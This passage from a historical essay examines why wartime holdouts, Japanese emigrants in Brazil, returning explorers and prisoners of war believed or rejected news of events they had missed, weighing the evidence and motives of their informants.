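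The next morning he reread the newspapers and found two lines reporting that Lieutenant Francisco Díaz Navarro had been posted to Málaga, in southern Spain. Díaz Navarro, his closest friend, had often said that when the war was over he would ask for a posting to Málaga, where his fiancée and family lived.

Martín Cerezo's reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. His friend had told him privately what he meant to do after the war.
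2. The newspaper reported that the friend had now done it.
3. The Filipinos could not have known of the plan, and would have had no reason to plant such a dull item if they had.
4. The newspaper was therefore genuine.
5. A Madrid newspaper had no motive to invent the loss of Spain's colonies, so Spain had lost them.

The fourth step matters most. The posting was only weak direct evidence about the war, though it did fit a plan that depended on peace. But it convinced him that the paper was genuine, so he had to take the rest of the news seriously. The match could have been chance, and its weight depends on how many officers received such postings, but it was far better evidence than the typeface.

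Nobody had intended the notice for him, either. Aguilar had simply gathered up newspapers from the ship. The notice convinced him because the people responsible for it were not trying to convince him of anything. For the same reason, Onoda trusted the islanders who left Suzuki alone at his camp.

The paper had been in the church for about three days. If Martín Cerezo had noticed the two lines when he first read it, he would have had no reason to plan a march or to shoot González Toca and Menache. By then, Spain had been at peace with the United States for almost six months, and the order to leave the church was more than three months old.

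He explained his decision to the men, and some of them still did not want to give up. He then offered terms to the Filipino commander, Lieutenant Colonel Simón Tecson, and threatened to fight to the death unless Tecson accepted them all. Tecson accepted the terms, all of which the besiegers had been offering throughout the siege. About 35 people walked out, to shouts of "Amigos!" On 30 June Aguinaldo decreed that they should be treated as friends, not prisoners, and given passes home.

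Martín Cerezo had refused a genuine release order in February and surrendered without one in June. Unlike Onoda and Yamashita, he seems to have needed to believe the news, but not to have needed anyone's permission to surrender. By 2 June, however, he had almost nothing to eat and had just failed to escape, so he might have surrendered within days anyway. It was also more flattering to say that the truth had convinced him than that hunger had. But his account meant that he had shot two men a day too early, and he could have told a less damning version.

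In his memoir he is unusually frank about why he held out. He says it would be hard to explain, but that he did it "principally, I believe through mistrust and obstinacy". He adds that patriotism and the attraction of glory had helped the men talk themselves into the idea that they must not surrender, and that giving up seemed an unworthy end to so much suffering. Mistrust would give him a reason to ask for better proof, but the other motives would give him reasons not to want any, which fits his refusal to accept the result of a test he had set himself.

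### Burning whalers after the surrender

Nobody could send a neutral witness to Baler. The Filipinos and the Americans were both enemies, and the garrison suspected every Spaniard of being a captive or a traitor. James Waddell, who commanded the Confederate raider *Shenandoah* in the American Civil War, did have a neutral witness.

In June 1865 Waddell was hunting American whaling ships in the Bering Sea. General Robert E. Lee had surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April, and the last large forces had followed by early June. Waddell learned of Lee's surrender from San Francisco newspapers aboard a captured vessel, but the newspapers also carried a proclamation by Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, that the war would go on. Waddell kept capturing whaling ships, including about ten on 28 June.

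Waddell could accept the newspapers as genuine and accurate and still suppose that the Confederacy was fighting, because they were weeks old and Lee, whose surrender they reported, commanded only one of several armies. The whaling captains' claims that the war was over were less useful to him, because he was about to burn their ships and they would have said so whether or not it was true.

In early August Waddell met the *Barracouta*, a British merchant ship about two weeks out of San Francisco. Its crew told him that all the Confederate armies had surrendered and that Davis was in prison. Waddell stowed his guns below deck and sailed round Cape Horn to Liverpool, where he handed his ship over to the British authorities in November.

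Britain was neutral, and the *Barracouta*'s crew had nothing to gain by deceiving him. They had fresher and more complete news than the whalers, so it is hard to say how much their neutrality mattered. The risk of hanging also pushed him to believe them, because any capture he made after learning that his government no longer existed would be piracy.

### An armistice without its terms

General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck believed the enemy's news almost at once but got its main point wrong. He had led a small German force, most of them African soldiers, through four years of mobile warfare in East Africa. On 13 November 1918, in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), his men captured a British dispatch rider carrying a telegram about the armistice signed two days earlier. The British commander, General Jacob van Deventer, said in the telegram that he was ordering his troops to stop fighting unless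 attacked and expected the Germans to do the same.

Van Deventer was offering to stop fighting first, as Martín Cerezo had demanded of his besiegers nineteen years earlier. Lettow-Vorbeck could watch whether the British kept their word, and he would lose little by waiting.

But the telegram did not give the terms. Lettow-Vorbeck wrote afterwards that he knew nothing of conditions in Germany and felt sure that the war had ended favourably for his country, or at least not unfavourably. His own force was undefeated, which probably encouraged this belief, although it was very weak evidence about the Western Front. When a British official told him of the revolution in Germany and the Kaiser's abdication, he thought the news very improbable, and he did not believe it until he was on his way home months later. He still surrendered his force at Abercorn on 25 November.

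### Matching the test to the doubt

Each way of checking the news guards against a different kind of deception. A detail a forger could not know shows where a message came from, but its author may still be mistaken. A neutral witness has no motive to lie, but he may have heard little. A demonstration agreed in advance shows what the other side can do, as when the *Uranus* moved, or what it is willing to do, as when the British held their fire. Although that ceasefire was real, Lettow-Vorbeck could not tell from it who had won.

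Martín Cerezo doubted Aguilar's loyalty, but he tested whether Aguilar had a ship. A private question would have addressed that doubt much better. He could have asked for something that only his family or Díaz Navarro knew, and an honest headquarters in Manila could have got the answer from Spain. By late May he was probably too short of food to wait for a reply, but he had more than three months to wait in February, when Olmedo stood outside the church with a genuine order.

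## Why did many Japanese in Brazil believe that Japan had won?

Asking relatives privately would also have helped the Japanese emigrants in Brazil, but ordinary post from Japan did not resume until September 1946. By then some of them had insisted for a year that Japan had won the war, and a few had killed neighbours who said otherwise. People called the believers the kachigumi, or "victory group". They were civilians in towns and farming settlements where they could buy newspapers and some people nearby accepted the defeat, so isolation like Onoda's on Lubang cannot explain their disbelief.

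### A community that meant to go home

Japanese emigration to Brazil began in 1908. According to Jacobowitz (2024), in *A política do revanchismo*, about 189,000 people came before the war, and the community numbered 250,000 in the mid-1940s, including Brazilian-born children. Most lived in the interior of São Paulo state and in neighbouring Paraná, and many never learned Portuguese. Carvalho, in *Japan's Second World War Victory*, describes self-sufficient settlements modelled on the Japanese village, where people registered births and marriages with the Japanese consulate.

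Few of the Japanese in Brazil had planned to stay. Shungoro Wako interviewed 12,000 Japanese in the Bauru district in the late 1930s and found that 85 per cent wanted to return to Japan, including many born in Brazil who had never seen Japan. For these people, a Japanese defeat ruined the plan they had been saving for.

Brazil's government, under the dictator Getúlio Vargas, cut Japanese immigrants off from most news in their language. It banned Japanese-language newspapers in August 1941 and broke off relations with Japan in January 1942. The authorities in São Paulo then forbade Japanese people to speak their language in public, gather in private homes or travel freely. According to the National Diet Library's *Japanese community situations before and after the outbreak of the war*, the immigrants felt abandoned when the Japanese diplomats sailed home in July 1942. A year later, the police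 gave all Japanese in the port of Santos 24 hours to leave.

### One trusted station

After the ban, emigrants could still get news from Brazilian newspapers and radio, and from Radio Tokyo on short wave. According to the National Diet Library's *Split and antagonism in the Japanese community (1)*, even those who could read Portuguese dismissed the Brazilian papers as Allied propaganda. They trusted Radio Tokyo and did not consider that it might broadcast propaganda too.

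Japanese in Brazil had some reason to distrust the Brazilian press. It had published a map, supposedly drawn by the Japanese general staff, that showed the Amazon as a future naval base. In 1942 the Brazilian government's propaganda agency released a story about a plot hatched in Tokyo to seize São Paulo. A Japanese farmer who had read such stories about his own community could reasonably discount what the same papers printed about the war. But he had no similar reason to trust the Japanese government, which had reported victories almost until the war ended.

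Most Japanese in Brazil heard about the defeat by word of mouth. Carvalho cites a later survey in which 64 per cent gave this as their main source of information about it, 20 per cent named short-wave broadcasts or clandestine publications, and only 3 per cent named Brazilian newspapers and radio. A settler who heard the same story from ten neighbours might therefore have been hearing one man's account of one broadcast.

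Radio Tokyo itself then reported the surrender, in a broadcast that reached Brazil on 14 August, local time. The news stunned the Japanese who heard of it, according to the National Diet Library. Within a week, a rumour was spreading that the Allied fleet had sunk in the Sea of Japan, and people celebrated in the streets. A man interviewed for Discover Nikkei's *Makegumi* remembered a lieutenant rushing into his office to warn him that a group of colonists might march through town with rising-sun flags.

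Many emigrants seem to have heard the news of Japan's surrender from the station they trusted most, believed it for a few days, and then changed their minds, unlike Onoda's group, which rejected the first message it saw. The poor reception and the emperor's unfamiliar voice made it easier to explain away a report that had already shocked them, but the wish for a different outcome probably influenced them more than any fault in the broadcast.

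Seiichi Tomari, one of the leading believers, wrote in his diary on 15 August that it should have been a day of joy, but people deceived by the United States were talking about surrender. In a photograph caption in *Dirty Hearts*, a journalist's history of the movement, Morais writes that Tomari wept and went sleepless for many nights after he learned of the surrender. If both accounts are right, he was less sure of victory than his diary suggests.

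### What the kachigumi answered

Believers argued that if Japan had lost, the emperor and political leaders would have been killed or killed themselves. Onoda reasoned in much the same way on Lubang, presumably because he had been taught the same thing.

Discover Nikkei's *Winners and losers* records two more objections to the news of defeat: it was strange for the emperor's sacred edict to appear in newspapers in Portuguese, and Tokyo would surely have sent an official envoy to a country where 200,000 of its people lived. The second expectation was reasonable, since Hirohito did send princes to his overseas commands. But a government under foreign occupation is much less able to send envoys to Brazil than a victorious one with a navy. The envoy's absence was therefore evidence of defeat, and that evidence grew stronger each month that nobody came.

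Some believers also fabricated evidence. They circulated a photograph of President Truman, with American naval officers beside him, bowing to the emperor. Morais reproduces a fake speech from the throne, counterfeit currency that supposedly proved Japan's conquests, and a fake Philippine stamp that alluded to the victory. In the settlement of Monte Alegre, a youth group handwrote a newsletter with a warning in red to keep it away from foreigners. The newsletter's last issue, in January 1946, still announced that Japan had won the war and was freeing Asia from Britain and the United States, according to Discover Nikkei's *Information on Victory as Fake News*.

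The secrecy was sensible, because the police might have arrested the readers. It also kept outsiders from seeing the newsletter and pointing out its mistakes.

### The rescript arrives

The strongest documentary evidence of Japan's defeat reached Brazil in early October 1945 through the Brazilian branch of the International Red Cross. It consisted of the text of the emperor's announcement that the war was over (the imperial rescript) and a message from Foreign Minister Togo to Japanese living abroad. Chibata Miyakoshi, a former diplomat who had run the Brazilian branch of a Japanese emigration company, received both documents and called a meeting of community leaders on 3 October. The leaders decided to pass them on to the settlements.

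Neither text arrived in Japanese. The National Diet Library's *Imperial rescript ending the war* describes both as translations from French, while Carvalho writes that the edict was in English with a preamble in French. Miyakoshi's group had to translate the emperor's words back into Japanese, so the settlers did not receive his original wording. A suspicious reader could easily find phrases that no court official would have used.

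Jinsaku Wakiyama, a retired army colonel who ran a cooperative in the town of Bastos, signed the covering document. He was hard to dismiss as a friend of the Allies. Brazilian police had arrested him during the war, and the National Diet Library's *U.S. War Department Military Intelligence Division information on Japanese secret military organizations* links the arrest to an American report of a secret Japanese force near São Paulo. Morais also lists him among the companions of Junji Kikkawa, the retired officer who founded the largest victory association. Given his rank and record of loyalty, Wakiyama's signature should have been strong evidence that the rescript was genuine.

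The believers accused the translators of bad faith. One of them told the leaders that, as members of the community's upper class, they had "translated for your own ends the Imperial Edict". Others called Miyakoshi and his colleagues traitors. Miyakoshi had planned to visit the main settlements and explain the documents himself, but he judged this too dangerous and sent printed copies, so the settlers had nobody to question.

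Some people in the community could read the Red Cross texts, so they could check the charge of mistranslation. An emigrant interviewed by Discover Nikkei recalled that those who accepted the defeat were mostly people who knew Portuguese or English. But these were often prosperous people whom the believers already distrusted. Carvalho points to quarrels between richer and poorer Japanese that went back to the 1920s, and argues that successful families had more to gain from accepting the defeat and settling in Brazil. This could explain why they spread the news so actively, but it gave them much less reason to invent it, since they lost a homeland too.

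Miyakoshi's circle handled most of the later evidence. On 19 October they asked the American consul general for recent newspapers and magazines from Japan, which arrived on 16 March 1946. They later collected names for a postcard scheme. The Red Cross, the Japanese press and relatives at home were independent sources, but their messages reached the settlements through the same few men, so a believer could dismiss them all together, as Onoda had.

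Neutral messengers did not convince the kachigumi either. Sweden represented Japanese interests in Brazil, and on 3 June 1946 its consulate distributed a message from Prime Minister Yoshida. On 19 July, São Paulo's government assembled about 600 kachigumi representatives and tried to persuade them, but they refused to listen. Carvalho describes a meeting at the seat of government, probably this one, where a Swedish minister read out the rescript and explained the terms of surrender. Waddell had believed a British crew that met him alone at sea, but these men heard the Swede as guests of a government that had banned their newspapers and was arresting their friends, with hundreds of other believers watching how each of them reacted.

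### What it cost to agree

Kikkawa had founded his association in February 1944 to stop Japanese farmers from producing mint and silk. Brazil sold both to the United States, which used mint in explosives and silk in parachutes. Several groups of young men had already burned down sheds and processing plants. The association took the name Shindo Renmei, roughly the "Federation of Loyal Subjects", in May 1945. Before Japan surrendered, it had members and local branches, and it often called wealthy Japanese people traitors.

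After August its supporters turned on anyone who publicly accepted the defeat. They painted accusations on houses and nailed wooden grave tablets to doors. On 7 March 1946 they killed Ikuta Mizobe, the executive director of the Bastos cooperative. On 1 April they killed Chuzaburo Nomura, who headed an association for Japanese education, and tried to kill a former ambassador to Argentina. On 2 June they killed Wakiyama. According to Morais, the colonel refused an offer to let him commit suicide and said he was no traitor. The last murder took place on 10 January 1947.

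Jacobowitz counts 23 killings and 147 assaults between January 1946 and January 1947. Carvalho reports 16 deaths and 49 attacks of all kinds, though she counts attacks only from March. Even the higher total is small for a community of 250,000, but the killers chose people everybody knew, so a farmer who had read the rescript and believed it had good reason not to say so.

Carvalho writes that complete silence about the defeat became the rule. This made the belief seem more widely held than it was, because someone who heard only believers speak could assume that everyone else believed too. Families could still read a Brazilian paper or listen to the radio at home, but the threats limited which of these sources they could openly rely on.

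The police response also gave people reasons to hide what they thought. To identify members of Shindo Renmei, officers ordered suspects to step on a photograph of the emperor and clean their shoes with the Japanese flag, and suspected anyone who refused. Many people who knew Japan had lost would also have refused, out of reverence for the emperor. After a Japanese man killed a Brazilian in the town of Osvaldo Cruz in July 1946, Brazilian crowds attacked Japanese homes indiscriminately.

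The New Statesman (2008) reports tens of thousands of arrests, while Morais counts 1,000 people imprisoned and 381 charged. The larger figure may include everyone the police held briefly for questioning. The authorities sent about 170 people to a prison on Anchieta Island, off the coast of São Paulo, and ordered deportations that they never carried out. Neither Brazil nor Japan wanted to pay for them.

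### Selling the victory

Swindlers sold return tickets, plots of land in territory that Japan had supposedly conquered, and old yen notes to emigrants who expected to go home to a victorious empire. The yen trade looked familiar because emigrants had bought yen on the black market before the war for their eventual return. But Japan replaced its currency after the surrender, which made the old notes worthless.

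According to another rumour, sixteen Japanese ships would arrive at Santos on 24 September 1945 to collect loyal subjects. About two thousand people travelled there from the interior, and when a new rumour moved the arrival to Rio de Janeiro, they set off for Rio. Many had sold everything they owned. This is the best evidence that many of the kachigumi were sincere, because someone who only wanted to avoid trouble with his neighbours would have had no reason to sell his farm.

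Time's 1946 report *BRAZIL* blames the swindlers for the belief itself. It claims that they were still selling "victory stocks" in Java and the Philippines a year after the surrender, and that they used terrorism to protect their market. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the celebrations began within a week of the surrender and the association behind most of the violence was older than the frauds. The swindlers more likely exploited an existing belief and then had a strong motive to sustain it.

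### How many believed it

The usual estimate is that 70 to 90 per cent of Japanese in Brazil believed that Japan had won. Carvalho traces a figure of 85 per cent to research by Seiichi Izumi and Hiroshi Saito in 1952 and 1953. That figure covers the south of the country, where 96 per cent of the community lived. Discover Nikkei gives 70 to 80 per cent without naming a source.

Izumi and Saito asked people what they had believed seven years earlier. By the time they were asked, most respondents knew that Japan had lost, and some must have been too embarrassed to admit that they had ever thought otherwise, which would make the figure too low. But if the figure includes people who had gone along with the kachigumi out of fear or loyalty to their neighbours, it would be too high. Shindo Renmei's reported membership of 101,305 has the same problem, because joining was also a way to stay safe.

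So the number of convinced believers in late 1945 is unknown. They were probably a majority, since even the leaders who opposed the kachigumi thought they were opposed by most ordinary settlers.

### How the belief faded

Izumi reported that by the end of 1946, 90 per cent of the community understood that Japan was defeated. If both his figures are roughly right, most of the believers changed their minds, or at least what they said, in about sixteen months.

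Mail from Japan may have persuaded some believers that Japan had lost. In May 1946 the leaders who accepted the defeat gave the American consulate a list of 52 people, including arrested members of Shindo Renmei, with the addresses of their relatives and friends in Japan. Postcards from these relatives arrived in December. General mail had resumed on 10 September, and Japanese radio twice asked listeners to write to anyone they knew in Brazil. People could read a relative's card without relying on Miyakoshi's translation, write back with questions, and change their minds privately.

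But only 572 postcards left Japan for Brazil that September, about one for every 440 people in the community. The mail was too late and too scarce to explain most of the change by December. The mass arrests probably did more, since they removed many of the men who punished dissent, which let people admit what they already suspected. A year without ships must also have helped.

Some people still believed in Japan's victory even as more information became available. Brazil's new constitution lifted the ban on Japanese-language newspapers in 1946, and in January 1947 the *Paulista Shimbun* began to publish for those who accepted the defeat. On 1 January 1947, the revived *Burajiru Jiho* ran a headline about Japan's "Glorious Spring of Victory". JACAR's *Burajiru Jihō*, a Japanese archive's entry on the paper, records that it closed in 1952 while the feud was still going on. Carvalho lists emissaries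 from Japan and a delegation of emigrants who went to see the country for themselves among the efforts that failed.

A relief campaign that began in March 1947 eased the hostility between the two sides. It collected money and goods for war victims in Japan, so people who believed Japan had won could help the hungry there without first admitting they had been wrong. Only about a tenth of the community took part. From 1952, tens of thousands of new immigrants arrived who had lived through Japan's defeat and occupation. The two factions were still quarrelling in 1955, and in the late 1990s the town of Promissão still had two Japanese associations, one descended from each side.

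In July 2024 the Brazilian state apologised for its treatment of the immigrants. In ABC News' *Brazil apologizes for post-WWII persecution of Japanese immigrants*, Eneá de Stutz e Almeida, president of the government's Amnesty Commission, named torture and racism among the wrongs. According to Asia News Network's *Brazil apologises for World War II-era persecution of Japanese immigrants*, the request mainly concerned the removal of about 6,500 people from Santos and the imprisonment of 172 on Anchieta, and the applicants did not ask for money. The commission heard about a young man who killed himself after the police jailed and tortured him for refusing to step on a Japanese symbol.

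## Why did returning expeditions mostly accept the news?

In Brazil, a Japanese settler who admitted that Japan had lost risked being attacked by his neighbours. Explorers, sailors and holidaymakers who return after months without news seldom face that kind of risk, and they seldom hear the news from an enemy demanding their surrender. In the best-known cases, the returning travellers believed the news almost immediately, even when it was very strange. Some had been about as isolated as the holdouts, so isolation alone cannot explain why the holdouts disbelieved.

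### Shackleton at Stromness

Sir Ernest Shackleton sailed from South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic, on 5 December 1914 to try to cross Antarctica. The First World War had begun four months earlier. He had last heard reliable news of it in Buenos Aires in October, when many people expected it to end within six months. He then lost his ship, the *Endurance*, in the ice. On 20 May 1916, after a long voyage in an open boat, he crossed the mountains of South Georgia on foot with Frank Worsley and Tom Crean and reached the whaling station at Stromness.

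By Shackleton's account, he gave the station manager, Thoralf Sørlle, his name and then asked, "Tell me, when was the war over?" Sørlle answered that it was not over and that millions were being killed. Shackleton doesn't mention doubting this or asking for proof.

His mistake was easy to give up because he had no evidence that the war had ended, only a 1914 forecast he had assumed was correct, and none of his plans depended on it.

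Shackleton also knew something about the man he was asking. According to the Dictionary of Falklands Biography's *SORLLE, THORALF*, Sørlle had managed Stromness since 1912. Shackleton had spent a month on the island in late 1914, and he asked for Sørlle by name and expected to be recognised. Sørlle came from neutral Norway. The war was good for business because some whalers on the island sold oil to British munitions works, but Sørlle had nothing to gain by telling a castaway it was still going on.

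Shackleton could be wary of a source when he had reason to be. The evening before he left in 1914, a ship arrived whose pro-German captain and crew told him of British and French defeats. In his account, he put "news" in quotation marks and wrote that he would have preferred to hear it from a friendlier source. Yet he believed Sørlle, who gave him far worse news in 1916.

Shackleton could also soon check what Sørlle had told him. The next morning Sørlle took him to Husvik, where Shackleton met a magistrate he had known for years, so he would have found out within a day if Sørlle had been lying. On 31 May he reached the Falkland Islands, which had a telegraph cable to London.

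Shackleton and his two companions found it easier to believe that the war was still going on than to imagine it. They heard about the trenches, poison gas, the sinking of the *Lusitania* and the Gallipoli campaign all at once. Shackleton wrote that the news almost stunned them at first, and that they got used to it gradually.

The whalers found Shackleton's own news harder to believe. When he told the man in charge of the wharf that his party had come over the island, the man repeated the words in what Shackleton calls a tone of entire disbelief. Sørlle thought he recognised Shackleton's voice but took him for the mate of another ship.

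### Ross, two years dead

John Ross, a British naval officer, had to persuade his rescuers that he was alive. He had left England in 1829 to look for the North-West Passage and spent four winters trapped in the Arctic. Early on 26 August 1833, his lookout saw a sail. Some of the men insisted it was an iceberg, but the party launched its boats and rowed after it for hours.

A whaling ship finally sent out a boat, and Ross asked its mate for the ship's name. The mate said she was the *Isabella* of Hull, once commanded by Captain Ross. Ross said he was Captain Ross. The Royal Society's *The Victory’s crew saved by the Isabella*, a catalogue entry for an engraving of the rescue, quotes his complaint that the mate then "assured me that I had been dead two years".

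The mate was wrong, but he had good reason for his belief. Nobody at home had heard from Ross in four years, and The Spectator wrote that October that even the most hopeful had given him up. The *Isabella*'s captain, Humphreys, had tried to reach the area where Ross had disappeared, hoping more for traces of the expedition than for survivors. He had seen Ross's boats that day but assumed they belonged to another whaler, because he did not expect to find Ross alive.

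Ross writes that he easily convinced the mate, though he thought his men's appearance should have been enough. They were starving, unshaven and dressed in animal skins, and were obviously not whalers. Their condition would have been hard to fake. The mate could also question Ross in person, which he could not have done if the news had come by letter.

Once aboard, Ross's men caught up on four years of English politics while they washed, shaved and ate. Ross had sailed under George IV and reported to William IV on his return. Nothing in his account suggests that he doubted any of this news. In London, The Spectator accepted that he was back but warned that hardly any reliable details of his adventures had emerged.

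### Wednesday at sea, Thursday ashore

The survivors of Ferdinand Magellan's voyage around the world had better grounds for disbelief than Shackleton or Ross, because they had a written record that contradicted what they were told. The fleet left Spain in September 1519 with about 270 men. Magellan died in the Philippines, and on 9 July 1522 the last ship stopped for food at Santiago, in the Portuguese-held Cape Verde Islands.

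Antonio Pigafetta, the Italian who chronicled the voyage, writes in his *Relazione del primo viaggio intorno al mondo* that the crew told the men going ashore to ask what day it was. The Portuguese said it was Thursday, but by the ship's count it was Wednesday. Pigafetta could not see how he had made a mistake, because he had stayed healthy throughout the voyage and written an entry every day.

The Portuguese were rivals of Spain, and the crew was lying to them to get rice. The sailors said they had lost their foremast near the equator and that Magellan had gone ahead to Spain with the other two ships. One of them later gave the truth away, and the Portuguese detained thirteen men while the others fled. But the crew could trust the answer about the day of the week, because the Portuguese had no reason to lie about it and could not have known that it would surprise anyone.

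When the survivors reached Spain in September, their count was a day behind there too. Pietro Martire d'Anghiera, a historian at the court of Charles V, suspected an error. *The Discovery of the Celendrical Date Line* reproduces his account of questioning them. He first suggested that their priests had left out a day when tracking religious services. The men answered that so many experienced sailors could hardly have made the same mistake, and that many of them had kept count with their own books. He then asked whether they had forgotten that 1520 was a leap year, but they had given February 29 days.

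The men's answers were evidence against both explanations, though each was sensible. Pietro Martire took the problem to Gasparo Contarini, the Venetian ambassador and an astronomer, who worked out that the log and the local calendar were both right.

Sailors count a day each time the sun comes round. For someone who stays in Cape Verde, this takes 24 hours. A ship sailing west is moving the same way as the sun appears to move, so the sun takes slightly longer to catch up with it. The calculation goes as follows:

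1. The sun appears to travel 360 degrees around the Earth in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour.
2. Each 15 degrees that a ship sails west therefore delays its noon by one hour, compared with noon at its starting point.
3. After a full circuit of 360 degrees, the delays add up to 360 ÷ 15 = 24 hours.
4. If people on shore count *N* days during the voyage, the ship's crew counts *N* − 1.

The voyage took roughly 1,000 days, but a perfect log kept aboard would record only 999, with an average length of 24 hours, 1 minute and 26 seconds. Nobody aboard could have noticed the extra minute and a half, especially as the length of daylight was also changing with the seasons and the ship's latitude. Pigafetta's count was a day behind because he had seen one fewer sunrise than the people in Cape Verde, not because he had skipped an entry.

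Contarini also reasoned that ships going the other way would return with their calendars a day ahead. He imagined a Spanish fleet leaving Cape Verde to the west and a Portuguese fleet leaving to the east on the same day, then both returning at the same moment. If it was Thursday on the islands, it would be Wednesday for the Spaniards and Friday for the Portuguese.

Later travellers found this kind of difference. Francesco Carletti, a Florentine merchant, reached Nagasaki in 1597 after travelling west from Spain by way of Manila. He thought it was Saturday, while the Portuguese there, who had come east from Lisbon, said it was Sunday. By then Carletti could explain the difference, because each side had gone about halfway round the world and so was about twelve hours off, in opposite directions. In 1616 the Dutch navigator Jacob Le Maire arrived at Batavia, on Java, a day behind his countrymen,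 and his company went straight from Monday to Wednesday.

Onoda was also told things that conflicted with his beliefs, and he blamed a forger. Pigafetta neither accused the Portuguese of lying nor decided that his own log was careless, and he eventually learned of an explanation under which both the Portuguese and his log were right. His problem was easier than Onoda's, because accepting that it was Thursday required him to do almost nothing.

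### The joke on the Colorado

On 19 February 2020, Zach Edler, a rafting guide and schoolteacher, set off down the Colorado River through the Grand Canyon with more than a dozen other people. The coronavirus was already spreading but was not yet a pandemic. Edler said in a radio interview carried by the American public broadcaster SDPB (2020) that the group had no news for 25 days. According to Newser's *River Rafters Get Shocking News After 25-Day Trip*, they had a satellite phone but used it only to send a few one-way texts.

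A man from the rafting company met them when they came ashore in mid-March. He asked whether they had heard from anyone, and when they said no, he told them what had happened. "Half of us thought he was joking," Edler said.

This was a reasonable guess, because the rafters had been making the same joke. Somebody on these trips would always ask what they would do if they came back to a world where nothing was the same. In Always Mountain Time's *Steamboat rafters return to different world after 3-week raft trip during outbreak*, Patrick Keogh, who had just finished an 18-day trip, describes a version in which they come out to a nuclear war. Edler's group had no reason to think the company's man wanted to harm them, so they only had to work out whether he was serious.

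The rafters soon had evidence from people who could not have been in on a joke. In *Coronavirus*, Bartley (2020) interviewed Mason Thomas, who had also spent 25 days on the river. The first message he received was from his mother, telling him to call her immediately. Keogh and his partner drove past illuminated signs that read "Stay Safe" and "Stay Healthy", which were meant for every driver and could hardly have been a prankster's work.

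Onoda had dismissed radio news meant for other people, but he already had an elaborate theory that such news was forged. The rafters who doubted the news thought only that one man was teasing them, which could not explain a worried mother or a road sign.

Some travellers were also warned before they got back. ABC10 reported that one couple, Murphy and Murray, met hikers about ten days into a river trip of nearly three weeks. The hikers said the outbreak had got worse but knew few details. On 24 March, near the end of the trip, a woman from the rafting company waved anxiously from the shore. Murphy and Murray already knew about the virus, so they had to accept only that it had spread much further than they expected.

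### Moving stars

In 1978, Soviet geologists came across the Lykovs, a family who had lived alone in the Siberian forest for about forty years. They were Old Believers, members of a traditionalist branch of Russian Orthodoxy. Karp Lykov, the father, reportedly had little trouble accepting that people had put satellites into orbit, but would not believe that anyone had walked on the moon.

Since the 1950s, the family had noticed some stars moving quickly across the sky. Karp is said to have guessed, before any visitor explained it, that people were sending up lights. News about satellites therefore explained something he had already seen. He had seen nothing that a moon landing would explain, because the moon would have looked the same to him either way.

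He had seen the moving lights himself, so he did not need to take anyone's word for them. Trust in the visitors probably does not explain the difference, because the same Soviet outsiders brought both pieces of news. He also had reason to be wary of them, since he had taken his family into the forest to escape the Soviet authorities.

Seeing evidence firsthand does not always make true news easier to believe. Nakamura, on Morotai, saw faster and faster aircraft overhead and fitted them into his belief that the war was continuing. The Lykovs had no older belief that explained the fast-moving stars they saw, so they had few other explanations to weigh against the correct one, satellites.

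The story deserves some caution because Peskov first met the family four years after the geologists did. By then, Karp had had plenty of time to think about satellites and discuss them with visitors.

### Believing for the time being

Most of these travellers could believe the news provisionally. Shackleton could take Sørlle's word on Saturday and change his mind on Sunday if the magistrate at Husvik contradicted it. Pigafetta could ask about the date again in Spain, and a rafter could turn on his phone. None of them had to do anything irreversible before checking, whereas a holdout usually had to risk his life before he could check.

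A second source is not enough on its own to convince people, since the kachigumi in Brazil had several and still disbelieved the news. The clearest difference between them and the travellers is that the travellers had little to lose by believing. But the travellers usually also had a quick way to check the news and an informant with no reason to lie, so these few cases cannot show how much each advantage mattered by itself.

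These are also the cases that somebody thought were worth writing down. For centuries sailors came home to news that was months or years old, and most of them presumably believed it and left no record of doing so. Reporters had more reason to quote a rafter who thought the pandemic was a joke than one who simply believed the news. Acceptance is therefore probably even more common than these stories suggest.

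People also tend to embellish such stories when they retell them. In Shackleton's account, Sørlle comes to the door and says only "Well?" In the Dictionary of Falklands Biography, he asks, "Who the hell are you?"

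## What did long-term prisoners make of news from their captors?

A prisoner of war hears most of his news from an enemy who wants to weaken his loyalty, whereas returning travellers mostly heard it from people who had nothing to gain by misleading them. The prisoner also cannot leave the camp to check what he hears. His captors can mislead him without lying, by choosing which news to pass on. John McCain, a US Navy pilot and later a senator, was a prisoner in North Vietnam from 1967 to 1973. In an article reprinted by Flagstaff Business News, he recalls that his captors regularly told him about American race riots, assassinations and antiwar protests, and tried to keep good news out.

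A prisoner could believe only true reports and still end up with a false picture of his country. *American Prisoners of War in Germany*, an American report from the Second World War, describes men reading about strikes at home in German newspapers, which covered them at length. The news enraged the prisoners, and many began to doubt that Americans had the spirit to win. They were right to believe that the strikes had happened, but they concluded too much from stories the enemy had chosen for them.

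### Cities that were still standing

The United States held about 371,000 German prisoners when the war in Europe ended. *Re-Education of German Prisoners of War in the United States* (Williams, 1993) divides them into roughly 140,000 men captured in North Africa, 50,000 captured in Italy and 182,000 who surrendered after the Normandy landings. Those captured in North Africa included many dedicated Nazis.

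Williams, drawing on Arnold Krammer's history *Nazi Prisoners of War in America*, writes that German prisoners had heard that their air force had levelled all of America's coastal cities. They landed at New York, Norfolk or Boston and were astonished to find the cities intact. On the trains inland, some thought the hundreds of miles of rich countryside were a ruse.

A prisoner in England reacted similarly. Papers Past's *Prisoners' Shock*, a wartime press report, quotes a German who came ashore at a south-coast port that, according to German news, no longer existed. "We must be somewhere else," he said. If he meant it, he doubted where he was rather than the news. But he may have been joking, and the story comes from the British press, which had reason to favour it.

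An undamaged New York proved that one German report was false, though it didn't show who was winning the war. It should have made the prisoners less sure of everything else from the same source. Yet Steinbach (1997), in *Die Brücke ist geschlagen*, finds that most of the men from North Africa still believed in a German victory and dismissed reports of Allied victories and Nazi crimes as propaganda. Some of what they saw in America also fitted what they had learned at home. For instance, the American soldiers at the ports struck them as undisciplined.

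### The price of repeating the news

A German prisoner who believed the Allied news also had reason to keep quiet about it. Squads of Nazi prisoners beat men just for bringing word of the Normandy landings. After the Allies took Naples, a prisoner who presented the war news to his camp was called a traitor and soon gave up the job. The Americans let prisoners help run their camps, and sergeants loyal to Hitler often took control, sometimes of the mail as well.

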